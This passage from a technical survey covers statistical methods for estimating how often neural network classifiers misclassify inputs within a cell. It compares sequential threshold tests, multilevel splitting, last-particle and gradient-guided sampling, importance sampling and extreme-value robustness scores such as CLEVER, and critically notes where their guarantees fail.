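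An assessor can avoid the flaw by using the exact bound for each cell, but combining thousands of these bounds needs care because some will be wrong. Another option is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the sample with an assumption about λ_i made before testing. If the assumption is that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and its variance is never 0. A sample of 1,000 with no misclassifications then gives an estimate of about 0.001. This estimate fits the existing formulas, but even a perfect network would get an estimated λ of about 0.001, so the starting assumption needs its own justification.

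### Testing against a threshold

An assessor may only need to know whether λ_i is below some threshold θ, such as 0.001. Deciding this can take far fewer draws than estimating λ_i. If 15 of the first 50 draws are errors, the assessor can reject the cell without drawing thousands more. A sequential test checks the results as they arrive and stops as soon as they are clear enough to decide.

An ordinary confidence bound does not allow the assessor to decide whether to keep sampling after seeing the results. Suppose that θ is 0.01 and λ_i is very slightly higher, so the cell should fail. An assessor who accepts the cell if all 299 draws are correct will wrongly pass it 5% of the time. Now suppose that, if there is one error in those 299 draws, the assessor continues to 473, where the 95% limit for a single error also drops below 0.01. This wrongly passes the cell another 2.6% of the time, for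 a total of 7.6%, and every further check raises the total.

*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that a valid sequential test has to limit the chance of ever reaching a wrong decision, so that the limit holds whenever the tester stops. One way to do this is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. Another is to use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one for each sample size, with a stated probability that all of them are correct.

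Some confidence sequences give loose bounds when errors are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that adds the same margin to the observed error rate whether errors are common or rare. At 95% confidence, its upper bound after 1,000 correct draws is about 0.055, which is 18 times the exact bound for a sample size fixed in advance. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take about 3.4 million correct draws.

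Baluta and colleagues developed a threshold test for neural networks called PROVERO. The user chooses the threshold θ, a tolerance η and a permitted error probability δ. PROVERO returns "yes" if λ_i is at most θ and "no" if λ_i is above θ + η, in each case with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If λ_i is between these two values, either result is acceptable.

A "yes" is therefore evidence that λ_i is at most θ + η, which can be much higher than θ. In one set of experiments θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so a "yes" was evidence that λ_i was at most 0.0011, eleven times θ.

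PROVERO saves samples by trying easy comparisons first. To distinguish a failure probability of at most θ₁ from one above θ₂, it uses

(√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

samples. If δ is 0.01, distinguishing 0.1 from 0.2 takes about 640 samples, while distinguishing 0.1 from 0.101 takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO starts with wide gaps on either side of the threshold and halves them until one gives a clear answer. It tests the narrow gap between θ and θ + η only if all the others fail. Each comparison receives a share of δ, so the chance of a mistake in any of them stays within the limit.

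Baluta and colleagues tested 38 networks. Thirty-three classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had up to about 90,000 hidden neurons. The other five classified ImageNet photographs and had roughly 15 to 50 million hidden neurons. Fewer than 5% of the digit tests and 2% of the photograph tests ended without an answer.

The digit tests with a θ of 0.0001 and an η of 0.001 took 80,424 samples on average. For three of the photograph classifiers, with θ and η both at 0.001, the reported averages were between about 645,000 and 745,000. Baluta and colleagues compare PROVERO with a method that estimates the failure probability to the required precision regardless of the threshold, which would need 55 million samples. PROVERO used 687 times fewer samples than that method on the digits and about 74 times fewer on the photographs.

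That comparison overstates PROVERO's advantage, because the 55 million figure comes from a formula that must hold for every possible failure probability. For the digit setting, an assessor could draw 10,600 inputs and accept the cell if at most four are misclassified. Under the binomial distribution, a cell with a λ_i of 0.0001 would fail this test less than 0.5% of the time, and a cell with a λ_i of 0.0011 would pass it less than 1% of the time. The test therefore meets both of PROVERO's guarantees with about an eighth of the samples PROVERO uses on average. PROVERO needs more because it relies on Chernoff bounds, which are general formulas that overestimate the chance of a misleading sample.

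Li and colleagues replace the series of comparisons with a single sequential test. Their tool, ProCerDCL, checks whether compiling a network to run faster changes its predictions, but the test works for any kind of error. The test returns "yes" only when a valid upper bound on the failure probability is at or below θ, so a "yes" supports θ itself, with no tolerance added. It returns "no" only when a valid lower bound is above θ + η, and it returns no answer if it reaches a fixed maximum number of samples first.

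In four comparisons based on ordinary robustness tests, PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as ProCerDCL, even though PROVERO's guarantee is weaker. However, ProCerDCL's stricter rule leaves some cases undecided. In 840 checks for changes caused by compilation, with a threshold of 0.001, it accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided.

Frequent checking also increases the number of draws needed to accept a cell. ProCerDCL's default settings are θ = 0.01, η = 0.005 and δ = 0.01, which allow at most 22,105 samples. If it checks after every draw, divides the permitted error equally among the checks and uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, it needs 1,523 correct draws to accept an error-free cell. Checking after every 100 draws reduces this to 1,100, and a single test planned in advance would need only 459. A sequential test saves the most draws on cells with many errors, which it can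 reject almost immediately.

No test of this kind can accept a cell after far fewer draws than the no-failure bound requires. If a test accepts after n correct draws, a cell with a failure probability just above the threshold θ will pass with a probability of at least (1 − θ)^n. Keeping that probability below 5% takes about 3/θ draws, whatever the stopping rule. For θ = 10^-8, this is 300 million draws.

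### What sampling requires

To sample a cell, an assessor needs the cell's correct label, a way to draw independent inputs from the within-cell distribution, and the ability to run the network, but not access to its weights or structure. Each draw takes one forward pass, which is a single run of the network from input to output, so the computation per draw grows only as fast as the computation needed to run the network.

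This made sampling practical for networks that verifiers of the time could not handle. In 2020, Baluta and colleagues found that ERAN, then one of the most scalable verifiers, ran out of time on all five photograph classifiers. On the digit networks, ERAN left more than half the cases undecided when each pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. PROVERO answered "yes" or "no" in over 95% of the cases that ERAN did not decide, although its "yes" is weaker than a proof.

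Sampling also works for networks and disturbances that are hard to express as constraints for a verifier. Baluta and colleagues tested a network that adds random noise to its calculations, using 20,753 samples per image. Zhao lists other studies that sampled rotated and shifted images, and one that changed characters in an image generator's text prompts.

Because sampling runs the actual program, its results include the effects of rounding, but only for the settings used in the test. When Li and colleagues ran inputs one at a time instead of in batches of 256, 4 of one digit classifier's 25,088 predictions changed. That fraction, about 0.0002, hardly matters for a threshold of 0.01, but it would be far too large to ignore in a claim that λ_i is below 10^-6.

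A low failure probability is weak evidence that the nearest error is far away. Baluta and colleagues searched for the largest region around each image in which PROVERO still accepted a failure probability threshold of 0.001, and compared its size with the smallest change that an attack needed to cause an error. With 25 images per network, the average correlation was about 0.85. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with 100 images per network and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.93 for a small digit classifier under two compilers, but −0.01 and 0.05 for ResNet-50, a much larger network, on ImageNet photographs. On large networks, an assessor cannot assume that a cell is hard to attack because it passes a sampling test.

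## Sampling methods for very rare misclassifications

With simple random sampling, an assessor needs about 300 million correct draws to show that λ_i is no higher than 10^-8, and nearly all of them land far from any error. Counting errors also ignores the margins of the correct draws. Rare-event methods use these margins to steer later draws towards the inputs the network is most likely to misclassify.

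Webb and colleagues adapted one of these methods, multilevel splitting, to neural networks. Kahn and Harris introduced the basic idea in a 1951 paper on particle transmission.

### A rare event as a chain of common ones

Splitting sets a series of falling thresholds for the margin, a₁ > a₂ > … > a_K = 0. An input with a margin of 0 or less is also below every earlier threshold, so

λ_i = P(margin ≤ a₁) × P(margin ≤ a₂ | margin ≤ a₁) × … × P(margin ≤ 0 | margin ≤ a_(K−1)),

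where the vertical bar means "given that". If the thresholds are close together, none of these probabilities is small, and a modest sample can estimate each one.

Suppose the correct label in the two-neuron classifier scores 0.9999, so the margin is 0.9999 − |x| on a cell from −1 to 1. The network misclassifies only inputs where |x| is above 0.9999, so λ_i is 0.0001. The value of |x| is above 0.9 in a tenth of the cell, above 0.99 in a tenth of that region, above 0.999 in a tenth of that smaller region, and above 0.9999 in a tenth of that one. The product of these four probabilities of 0.1 is 0.0001. With 10,000 independent samples at each stage, the standard error of each factor is only 3% of its value.

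The adaptive version of the method sets the thresholds from the samples, so the assessor does not need to know them in advance. It starts with N ordinary draws from the within-cell distribution and sorts them by margin. Webb and colleagues usually kept the 10% with the lowest margins. The highest margin among those kept becomes the first threshold, and the first factor in the product is 0.1.

The method then draws N times from the surviving samples, with replacement, to restore the original number. Each survivor now has about ten copies, which add no information until they move apart. A procedure called Metropolis–Hastings moves them by proposing a small random step for each copy. It accepts the step if the new input is still in the cell and its margin is still at or below the threshold. Otherwise the copy stays where it is. This rule is enough for a uniform distribution. For other distributions,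 the chance of accepting a step also depends on how probable the new input is compared with the old one.

After M attempted moves per copy, the samples should be spread throughout the part of the cell below the threshold, much as fresh draws would be. The method then sorts them again, lowers the threshold and repeats the process. Once at least a tenth of the samples are errors, it sets the threshold to 0 and uses the share of errors as the last factor.

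Very short steps barely move the samples, while long steps usually land above the threshold and are rejected. Webb and colleagues therefore adjust the step length during the run, aiming for an acceptance rate of about 23%.

In a cell without errors, the threshold would approach the lowest margin in the cell but never reach 0. Webb and colleagues therefore added a stopping rule. The running product falls at every stage, and if it drops below a chosen value P_min, the method stops and returns an estimate of 0.

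### What one estimate costs

Each attempted move takes one forward pass, so a stage with N samples and M moves per sample takes N × M passes. Webb and colleagues used N = 10,000 and M = 1,000 in their main experiment, or 10 million passes per stage. Estimating a λ_i of 10^-8 takes eight stages, or about 80 million passes.

Under ideal conditions, the relative error of that estimate would be about 8.5%. Each factor of 0.1 has a relative variance of 0.0009, and over eight stages these add up to 0.0072, whose square root is 0.085. Simple sampling would need about 14 billion draws for the same accuracy. With only 80 million draws, there would be a 45% chance that none would be misclassified.

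| λ_i | Forward passes for splitting | Relative error under ideal conditions | Simple draws needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 30 million | 5.2% | 370,000 |
| 10^-6 | 60 million | 7.3% | 190 million |
| 10^-8 | 80 million | 8.5% | 14 billion |
| 10^-12 | 120 million | 10.4% | 93 trillion |

Each tenfold drop in λ_i adds one stage to splitting but multiplies the computation needed for simple sampling by about ten. At these settings, splitting needs less computation than simple sampling only when λ_i is below a threshold between 10^-5 and 10^-6.

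The passes are also harder to run in parallel than simple draws, which can run in any order on any number of machines. A graphics processor can move all 10,000 samples at once, but each move starts where the previous one ended, so the eight stages take 8,000 batches in sequence.

### How splitting performed in tests

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The dataset comes with 500 properties. Each describes a region of inputs and a condition that the network should satisfy throughout that region. The network is small enough for formal verification, which shows that 172 properties are violated and the other 328 hold.

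Splitting found violations of all 172 properties and returned 0 for the other 328. Simple sampling with 10^10 draws per property also returned 0 for those 328, but missed the violations of 8 of the 172. With 10^10 draws, simple sampling would miss a violation with a probability of 10^-9 only about once in 22,000 attempts, so the violations of these 8 properties almost certainly had probabilities below 10^-9.

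On the hardware of the time, a typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for simple sampling. This comparison is unfair to simple sampling when violations are common, because measuring a probability of 0.01 does not require 10^10 draws.

The researchers also found that changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference. Keeping a quarter or a half of the samples at each stage, instead of a tenth, biased the estimates for rarer violations and made the number of moves matter much more. Keeping more samples requires more stages, over which the effects of imperfect mixing can build up. Estimating a λ_i of 10^-8 takes 8 stages if a tenth of the samples are kept each time and 27 if half are.

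They then tested the method on images, adding uniform noise to every pixel. For MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each estimate took a few minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for 5 billion simple draws. On MNIST, 250 moves per stage gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 needed more moves, as its images have about four times as many input values.

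The largest test used a DenseNet, a deep image network with about 2 million parameters. Memory limited N to 300. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while 5 million simple draws took about an hour.

In all these image tests, splitting agreed with simple sampling wherever errors were common enough for both methods to work. This agreement is good evidence that splitting estimates the larger probabilities accurately, but it provides no evidence about its accuracy for the smallest ones. Five million draws would usually contain no errors if λ_i were below 10^-7, so the DenseNet estimates had no independent check in the range where splitting is most useful.

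### Robust points, bounded from both sides

Another experiment compared splitting with a verification method by Wong and Kolter, who had also used it to train networks to resist small changes to their inputs. Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier this way and took measurements on 50 test images during training. Wong and Kolter's verifier is incomplete and certifies only some of the images that are robust to changes of a given size, so the certified share is a lower bound on the share of robust images.

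Splitting gives an upper limit on the number of robust images. It counts an image as robust if the running estimate of the misclassification probability falls below P_min, here about 3 × 10^-109. It rejects an image only after finding a misclassified input, so it never rejects a robust one. Slow mixing can make the limit too high, but not invalid. Webb and colleagues say that lowering P_min can make the limit arbitrarily tight, but this is true only if the samples can reach the misclassified inputs.

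The verifier ran out of memory for pixel changes of up to 0.2 or 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and for changes of up to 0.1 during the first 31 rounds of robust training. Splitting worked in every case. It showed that training against changes of up to 0.1 also helped against changes of up to 0.2, but that robustness to changes of up to 0.3 started to decline after about 20 rounds. The memory problem occurred with a verifier from 2018, while the two-sided limit would work with any sound verifier.

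### What the estimate guarantees

If splitting returns a positive estimate, the cell must contain an error, because the run can reach a threshold of 0 only by finding one. The estimated probability of error is less certain.

In theory, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many runs. Webb and colleagues cite a proof of this by Bréhier and colleagues, which assumes that the margin has a continuous distribution and that the samples at every stage are perfect draws from the part of the cell below the threshold. In practice, the samples are imperfect because copies stay near their originals unless M is large. Statisticians call it slow mixing when samples take a long time to become independent of their starting points.

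Slow mixing biases the estimate, and a single run gives no confidence bound that accounts for this bias. Webb and colleagues repeated many of their estimates 30 times and found very little variation. The low variation shows that chance had little effect on those estimates, but the runs could still share the same bias.

An estimate of 0 means that the running product fell below P_min, which can happen even when the true λ_i is higher than P_min. With P_min set to 10^-8, an estimate of 0 therefore does not establish a 95% upper bound of 10^-8 on λ_i, let alone prove that the cell is free of errors.

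The danger is greatest when errors lie in an isolated pocket. For example, the margin in a cell might fall gradually to 0.1 at one corner, while the network misclassifies every input in a pocket elsewhere that occupies a millionth of the cell's volume. The margin stays high all around the pocket, and the true λ_i is 10^-6.

A run with N = 10,000 has a 1% chance of starting with a sample in the pocket. In the other 99% of runs, the survivors gather near the corner because the margins are lowest there. If the steps are too short to jump into the pocket, the samples never reach it, because moving there step by step would take them through inputs above the threshold. The run continues until the product falls below P_min and then returns 0.

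In 1% of runs, at least one of the 10,000 samples starts in the pocket, and usually only one does. It survives every stage and multiplies, so the final estimate is about 10^-4, which is 100 times too high. The average over all runs is the correct 10^-6, but almost no single run gives an estimate close to that.

With P_min set to 10^-8, each failed run would use about 80 million forward passes. The same number of simple draws would hit the pocket about 80 times. It is therefore worth using some of the forward passes for simple sampling, because 3 million draws without an error give a 95% upper bound of 10^-6 wherever the errors are in the cell. Running a verifier or an attack on the same cell can also help, because a confirmed counterexample shows that an estimate of 0 is wrong.

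### Replacing one sample at a time

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, used a variant of splitting called last-particle simulation (a particle is a sample) to build a pass-or-fail test with a stated error probability. Each stage removes only the sample with the highest margin, rather than nine-tenths of the samples, and the removed sample's margin becomes the new threshold. A copy of another sample then makes t attempted moves and takes its place.

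The run ends when even the sample with the highest margin is an error. Under ideal sampling, the number of removals before this happens follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. Its mean is N × ln(1/λ_i), so a cell with rarer errors takes more removals on average.

To test a cell, the assessor chooses a critical probability p_c and an error probability α, and uses this fact to calculate a number of removals m that a cell with λ_i = p_c would reach with probability at most α. If the run completes m removals, the cell passes. If it ends earlier, the cell fails and the method also returns an estimate of λ_i.

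With p_c = 10^-8, α = 0.01 and two samples, m is 53, because a cell exactly at the threshold would take about 37 removals on average and would reach 53 less than 1% of the time. At 40 moves per removal, the whole test takes about 2,100 forward passes. Simple sampling would need about 460 million correctly classified draws for the same confidence.

An error-free cell always passes, but using so few samples makes the test strict for other cells. A cell with a λ_i of 10^-10, a hundred times below the threshold, would pass only about 17% of the time. Increasing N makes the test better at telling such cells from those above the threshold, but it requires more removals.

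Two samples are also far too few to measure λ_i. Each removal halves the estimate, so a typical run on a cell with a λ_i of 10^-8 would return about 7 × 10^-12, more than a thousand times too low. The estimate is still correct on average because a small share of runs end early and give values that are much too high.

The guarantee holds for any number of samples, even two, but it assumes that each replacement is effectively an independent draw. Tit and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the proposed steps, the results approach those of independent draws exponentially fast as t increases. They do not say how large t must be for a particular network, and this test would also fail on the isolated pocket.

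Their comparison with Webb and colleagues describes the new method as more efficient by four orders of magnitude. It assumes that the older method typically uses about 1,000 samples, whereas the main experiments used 10,000. It also compares a test that only passes or fails a cell with a method designed to measure λ_i, so the gain in efficiency is not like-for-like.

### How the test compared with ERAN

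Tit and colleagues compared their test with the verifier ERAN on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for preventing collisions between aircraft. They checked five properties of each network, for a total of 225 cases. They ran their test with two samples, 40 moves per removal and a critical probability of 10^-50, and allowed ERAN 600 seconds per case.

| ERAN's result | Passed the last-particle test | Failed it |
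|---|---|---|
| Certified | 107 | 0 |
| Not certified | 9 | 103 |
| Solver reported "infeasible" | 1 | 4 |
| Out of time | 1 | 0 |

The test passed all 107 cases that ERAN certified and decided the 6 that ERAN left open. But it also passed 9 cases that ERAN had rejected. Tit and colleagues count these 9 as false passes and attribute them to a critical probability that was not low enough. The test made the same decisions in ten repeated runs.

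That explanation is hard to accept. These networks have five inputs, so a box with a probability of 10^-50 would have sides only a ten-billionth of the cell's width, which is finer than ordinary 32-bit numbers can usually represent. The result was also the same in every run, so bad luck does not explain it. It seems more likely that the samples could not reach the errors in 40 moves, or that some of ERAN's rejections were wrong.

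On MNIST, they compared the test with a faster, incomplete mode of ERAN on four networks, using a critical probability of 10^-35. The run times come from a laptop in 2021.

| Largest change per pixel | Certified by ERAN | ERAN's time | Passed the last-particle test | Test's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 5.69 s | 99% | 1.04 s |
| 0.03 | 62% | 5.92 s | 97% | 1.03 s |
| 0.06 | 28% | 8.13 s | 93% | 1.00 s |
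| 0.1 | 22% | 8.84 s | 85% | 0.96 s |

As in the comparison with Wong and Kolter, the two methods bound the share of error-free images from opposite sides. For changes of up to 0.1, the true share was between 22% and 85%. ERAN became slower as the changes grew, while the test became faster because it can stop as soon as both samples are errors.

In 784 dimensions, an inner box with nine-tenths of the cell's width holds only about 1.3 × 10^-36 of the cell's volume. The network could therefore misclassify every input in that box and still be below a threshold of 10^-35, which would be disastrous if real inputs cluster near the centre.

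The method also worked on ImageNet photographs, with a critical probability of 10^-15 and 20 moves per removal. Simple sampling cannot feasibly test a threshold this low. On 100 correctly classified images per network, the method averaged between 1,037 and 1,537 forward passes per image. With changes of up to 0.02 per pixel, 71% of the images passed for MobileNet, at about 21 seconds per image, and 81% passed for ResNet50, at about 34 seconds. No verifier checked these images, so nobody knows how many passed wrongly.

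### Using gradients to move the samples

A random step in hundreds of dimensions is unlikely to lead towards an error. The gradient shows which small changes to the input would lower the margin fastest, and software for training neural networks can already compute it. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, used the gradient to guide the moves.

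Hard thresholds do not suit this approach because the gradient is useful only if the target distribution changes smoothly. The 2023 method gives each input a weight of exp(−βV), where V is the margin for a correctly classified input and 0 for a misclassified one. When β is 0, every input has the same weight and the samples follow the within-cell distribution. As β grows, correctly classified inputs lose weight, and in the limit only misclassified inputs have any weight. At each increase in β, the method calculates the average factor by which the weights change, and the product of these averages is the estimate of λ_i.

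The method moves the samples using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives each sample a random push and then simulates its path like that of a ball rolling over a surface shaped by the margins. A simpler version, based on Langevin dynamics, takes one gradient-guided step at a time. Both use an acceptance rule to keep the samples consistent with the target distribution.

In a test on a linear model with a known failure probability of 10^-6, using gradients helped only a little, and the advantage vanished with a larger computing budget. At 10^-12, sampling with gradients was clearly better than sampling without them at every budget. Tit and colleagues counted each gradient as two forward passes, so this comparison includes the extra computation.

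On an MNIST image with an estimated failure probability of 2.7 × 10^-16, the splitting code of Webb and colleagues gave estimates that were far too low when it made few moves per stage. Its average estimate approached the reference value only with 500 or more moves per stage. The Hamiltonian method needed about 10, and its estimates varied much less from run to run.

The most worrying result came from ResNet18, a network with about 11 million parameters. For one ImageNet photograph, the gradient methods estimated a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10^-8, but the splitting code returned 0 even with what the paper calls large numbers of samples and moves. An assessor using only splitting would have recorded no chance of failure for that image.

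This is good evidence that slow mixing matters in practice, but the MNIST comparison used at most 1,024 samples, far fewer than the 10,000 that Webb and colleagues used for such images. The reference values also came from the gradient method itself. Simple sampling could have checked the ResNet18 result with about a billion draws, which should have included around 11 errors.

The gradient method needs access to the gradients of a model whose output changes smoothly with its input almost everywhere. Its guarantees hold only as the number of samples grows without limit, so they provide no error probability for a particular run. The rule for increasing β depends on assumptions that are hard to verify, and the researchers recommend tuning one of its settings for each type of network. Gradients point towards nearby errors, so the samples may miss a pocket of errors on the far side of the cell.

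### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws more heavily from regions where errors are likely, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose an assessor knows that all the errors in a cell lie in a small box with a millionth of the cell's volume. If 1% of uniform draws from that box are errors, λ_i is 0.01 × 10^-6, or 10^-8. Estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 10,000 draws from the box, compared with 10 billion under simple sampling.

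The assessor draws samples from a new distribution and weights each error by its original probability density divided by its density under the new distribution. The estimate is unbiased if the new distribution covers every possible error, but it is hard to know where the errors are.

In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) use optimisation to find the most probable misclassified inputs. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. The most probable misclassified input is then the one closest to the centre, with distance adjusted for the shape of the distribution. For a ReLU network, a solver can find this point exactly, using much the same constraints as a complete verifier.

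This first point is called a dominating point. The method draws a plane through it and excludes everything on the side away from the centre. If any errors remain, the solver finds the most probable one, and the process repeats until none are left. The sampling distribution is an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each dominating point.

Missing one of these points can make the estimate too low. Suppose a single input follows a standard Gaussian distribution and the network misclassifies it when it is above 4 or below −4.2. The true failure probability is about 4.5 × 10^-5. An assessor who finds only the first region and centres the draws on 4 will almost always get an estimate near 3.2 × 10^-5, which is 30% too low.

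The estimate is technically unbiased because a draw below −4.2 is still possible, but it would happen only about once in 10^16 draws and would carry a weight of at least 59 billion. Until such a draw occurred, the sample would give no sign of the missing region, and a confidence interval calculated from it would be misleadingly narrow. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* likewise warns that rare failures in self-driving cars can lead to dangerous underestimates that are extremely hard to detect.

 

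*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses a neural network to choose the sampling distribution and reports that this method needs only 1/43 as many samples as naive sampling.

Bai and colleagues prove that if the mixture includes every dominating point, the required number of samples grows only polynomially as errors become rarer in a particular way, whereas the number required by simple sampling grows exponentially. They tested the method on a network that classifies telescope images from 10 measured features and has two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Even this small network had 217 dominating points around one test input. With all of them in the mixture, 50,000 samples gave narrow confidence intervals.

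The search becomes very slow for images. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, applied it to an MNIST classifier that also had two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and there may have been many more.

Bai and colleagues argue that an assessor can often leave out the less important points. In the one-input example, if the second error region began at −5 instead of −4.2, missing it would lower the estimate by less than 1%. On the MNIST classifier, mixtures with between 1 and 41 points gave almost identical estimates, which also matched those from simple sampling where errors were common enough to allow a comparison. But they warn that leaving points out risks underestimating the probability, and recommend using all the points when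 it is feasible to find them.

The Gaussian assumption is another obstacle, because the reliability model usually assumes a uniform distribution within each cell. An assessor can convert Gaussian draws into uniform ones with a simple formula, as both papers by Tit, Furon and Rousset do. But the conversion is nonlinear, so the network is no longer piecewise linear as a function of the Gaussian draws, and the solver's exact method cannot be applied directly.

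Attacks search for errors much faster than exact solvers do. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses attacks to decide where to sample, and reports accurate estimates for a variety of MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Tit and Furon acknowledge that the method depends on how well the attack works and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. An attack looks for one nearby error without checking for others, so an assessor who uses attacks to place samples has no assurance that the samples cover every region that contributes to λ_i.

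## Extreme-value and fitted-tail estimates

Multilevel splitting reaches rare errors by moving samples towards them. Another approach, which takes less computation, is to draw a modest number of ordinary samples, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to the point where errors begin. Hydrologists do the same when they estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from a few decades of river records. They rely on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample.

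### What the theory predicts

Suppose a researcher takes n independent draws of some quantity, keeps only the largest, and repeats this many times. The maxima have a distribution of their own. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if that distribution settles into a fixed shape as n grows, after suitable shifting and rescaling, the shape must belong to one of three families. For a location a, a scale b and a shape c, the probability that the maximum is at most y is

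- Gumbel: exp(−exp(−(y − a)/b)) for every y
- Fréchet: exp(−((y − a)/b)^(−c)) for y above a, and 0 below it
- reverse Weibull: exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 above it.

Fréchet maxima have no upper limit, and the probability of large values falls slowly. Gumbel maxima also have no upper limit, but very large values are much rarer. Reverse Weibull maxima cannot exceed the endpoint a.

A related theorem from the 1970s concerns all the values beyond a high threshold, rather than only the largest. Under similar conditions, the amount by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

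P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale and ξ is a shape. A positive ξ corresponds to the Fréchet family and a negative one to the reverse Weibull family, in which case the tail stops at an excess of σ/|ξ|. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), which corresponds to the Gumbel family.

Both theorems describe limits as the sample size or the threshold grows indefinitely, so neither determines how many samples are needed for a good approximation with a particular classifier.

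### CLEVER's estimate of the distance to an error

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the theorem on maxima to build a robustness score called CLEVER. The score relies on the margin's Lipschitz constant L. If the margin at the centre of a region is g, the region contains no errors closer to the centre than g/L.

L is the maximum size of the margin's gradient in the region. Distance in a cell is the largest change to any one pixel, so the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its components. Software can compute the gradient at any point, but the largest size found among randomly sampled points is usually below the true maximum. CLEVER uses extreme value theory to estimate the true maximum from the sample.

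For one rival label, the algorithm draws 1,024 random points around the input, computes the size of the gradient at each, and keeps the largest. It repeats this 500 times, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, and uses the fitted endpoint as L. The score is the margin at the centre divided by L, capped at the radius of the sampled region. To cover every kind of error, the assessor repeats the procedure for each rival label and takes the lowest score.

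Suppose the margin at the centre is 2, the largest gradient in the sample has size 38, and the fitted endpoint is 40. The score is 2/40, or 0.05. If the gradient reaches 80 somewhere in the region, the formula guarantees safety only up to 0.025. Underestimating L therefore makes the network look safer than it is.

Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because the gradient is bounded, so its maxima must have an endpoint. That rules out the Fréchet family but not the Gumbel, because the maxima of some bounded quantities follow a Gumbel distribution. Another difficulty is that a ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of pieces, so its gradient takes only finitely many values. In large enough batches the maximum would be the same every time, and none of the three families describes a maximum that never varies. Large networks have so many pieces that the fit may still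 work well at practical batch sizes.

Weng and colleagues ran a standard goodness-of-fit test, which rejected the reverse Weibull distribution for almost none of the images. This is weak support, because the test rejects too rarely when the parameters were fitted to the same data, and a curve can match 500 maxima well but still have the wrong endpoint.

CLEVER estimates the distance to the nearest error, which is a poor guide to the probability of error. Suppose two cells each have 784 pixels and half-width ε. In the first, the network errs whenever one particular pixel rises by more than 0.5ε. In the second, it errs only when all 784 pixels rise by more than 0.5ε. The nearest error is 0.5ε from the centre in both cells, but under a uniform distribution λ_i is 0.25 in the first and about 10^-472 in the second.

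An assessor can therefore use the score only as an unproven claim that there is no error within a certain radius. If the score is at least ε, the claim covers the whole cell and implies that λ_i is 0. A lower score leaves λ_i almost unconstrained in high dimensions, as a partly verified cell does. The threshold of ε applies only if the score uses the same distance that defines the cell. Many published scores use Euclidean distance, and the corners of a 784-dimensional cell are a Euclidean distance of 28ε from its centre, so such a score would have to be at least 28ε to cover the cell.

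Huang and colleagues list this use of extreme value theory among verification methods with statistical guarantees, which they define as methods that attach a quantitative error tolerance to the claim. But CLEVER's algorithm returns a single number with no such tolerance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes the approach in its review of estimation methods.

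Comparing the score with known errors partly tests it, because a valid score can never exceed the distance to an error that an attack has found. Weng and colleagues made this comparison on 100 ImageNet photographs per network. With Euclidean distance, the score was too high for up to 4% of the images on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on the rival label. The excess was usually small. When distance was measured as the largest change to any pixel, no score was too high.

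However, those per-pixel scores were far below the distances that attacks found. On one MNIST network, the average score was 0.057, while the better of two attacks needed an average change of 0.288. On a similar CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 0.002 and 0.018. Many cells would fall between the two distances, so the score would not cover them and the attack would not find an error in them.

### When the gradients are misleading

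Comparing an estimate with attacks can miss a failure that affects both. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes one such failure, caused by gradient masking. Gradient masking is any feature of a network that makes its gradients useless for finding errors without removing the errors.

Goodfellow's example adds a first step that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The network behaves almost as before, but its output is constant between levels, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore estimates an L of zero and gives the highest possible score to a network that may be as fragile as the original.

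A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so it is outside CLEVER's stated scope. Goodfellow therefore replaced the vertical jumps with very steep ramps, which make the constant finite. For 784-pixel images, CLEVER's 512,000 samples contain about 400 million pixel values. If the ramps take up one ten-billionth of each step, there is a 96% chance that none of those values lands on a ramp.

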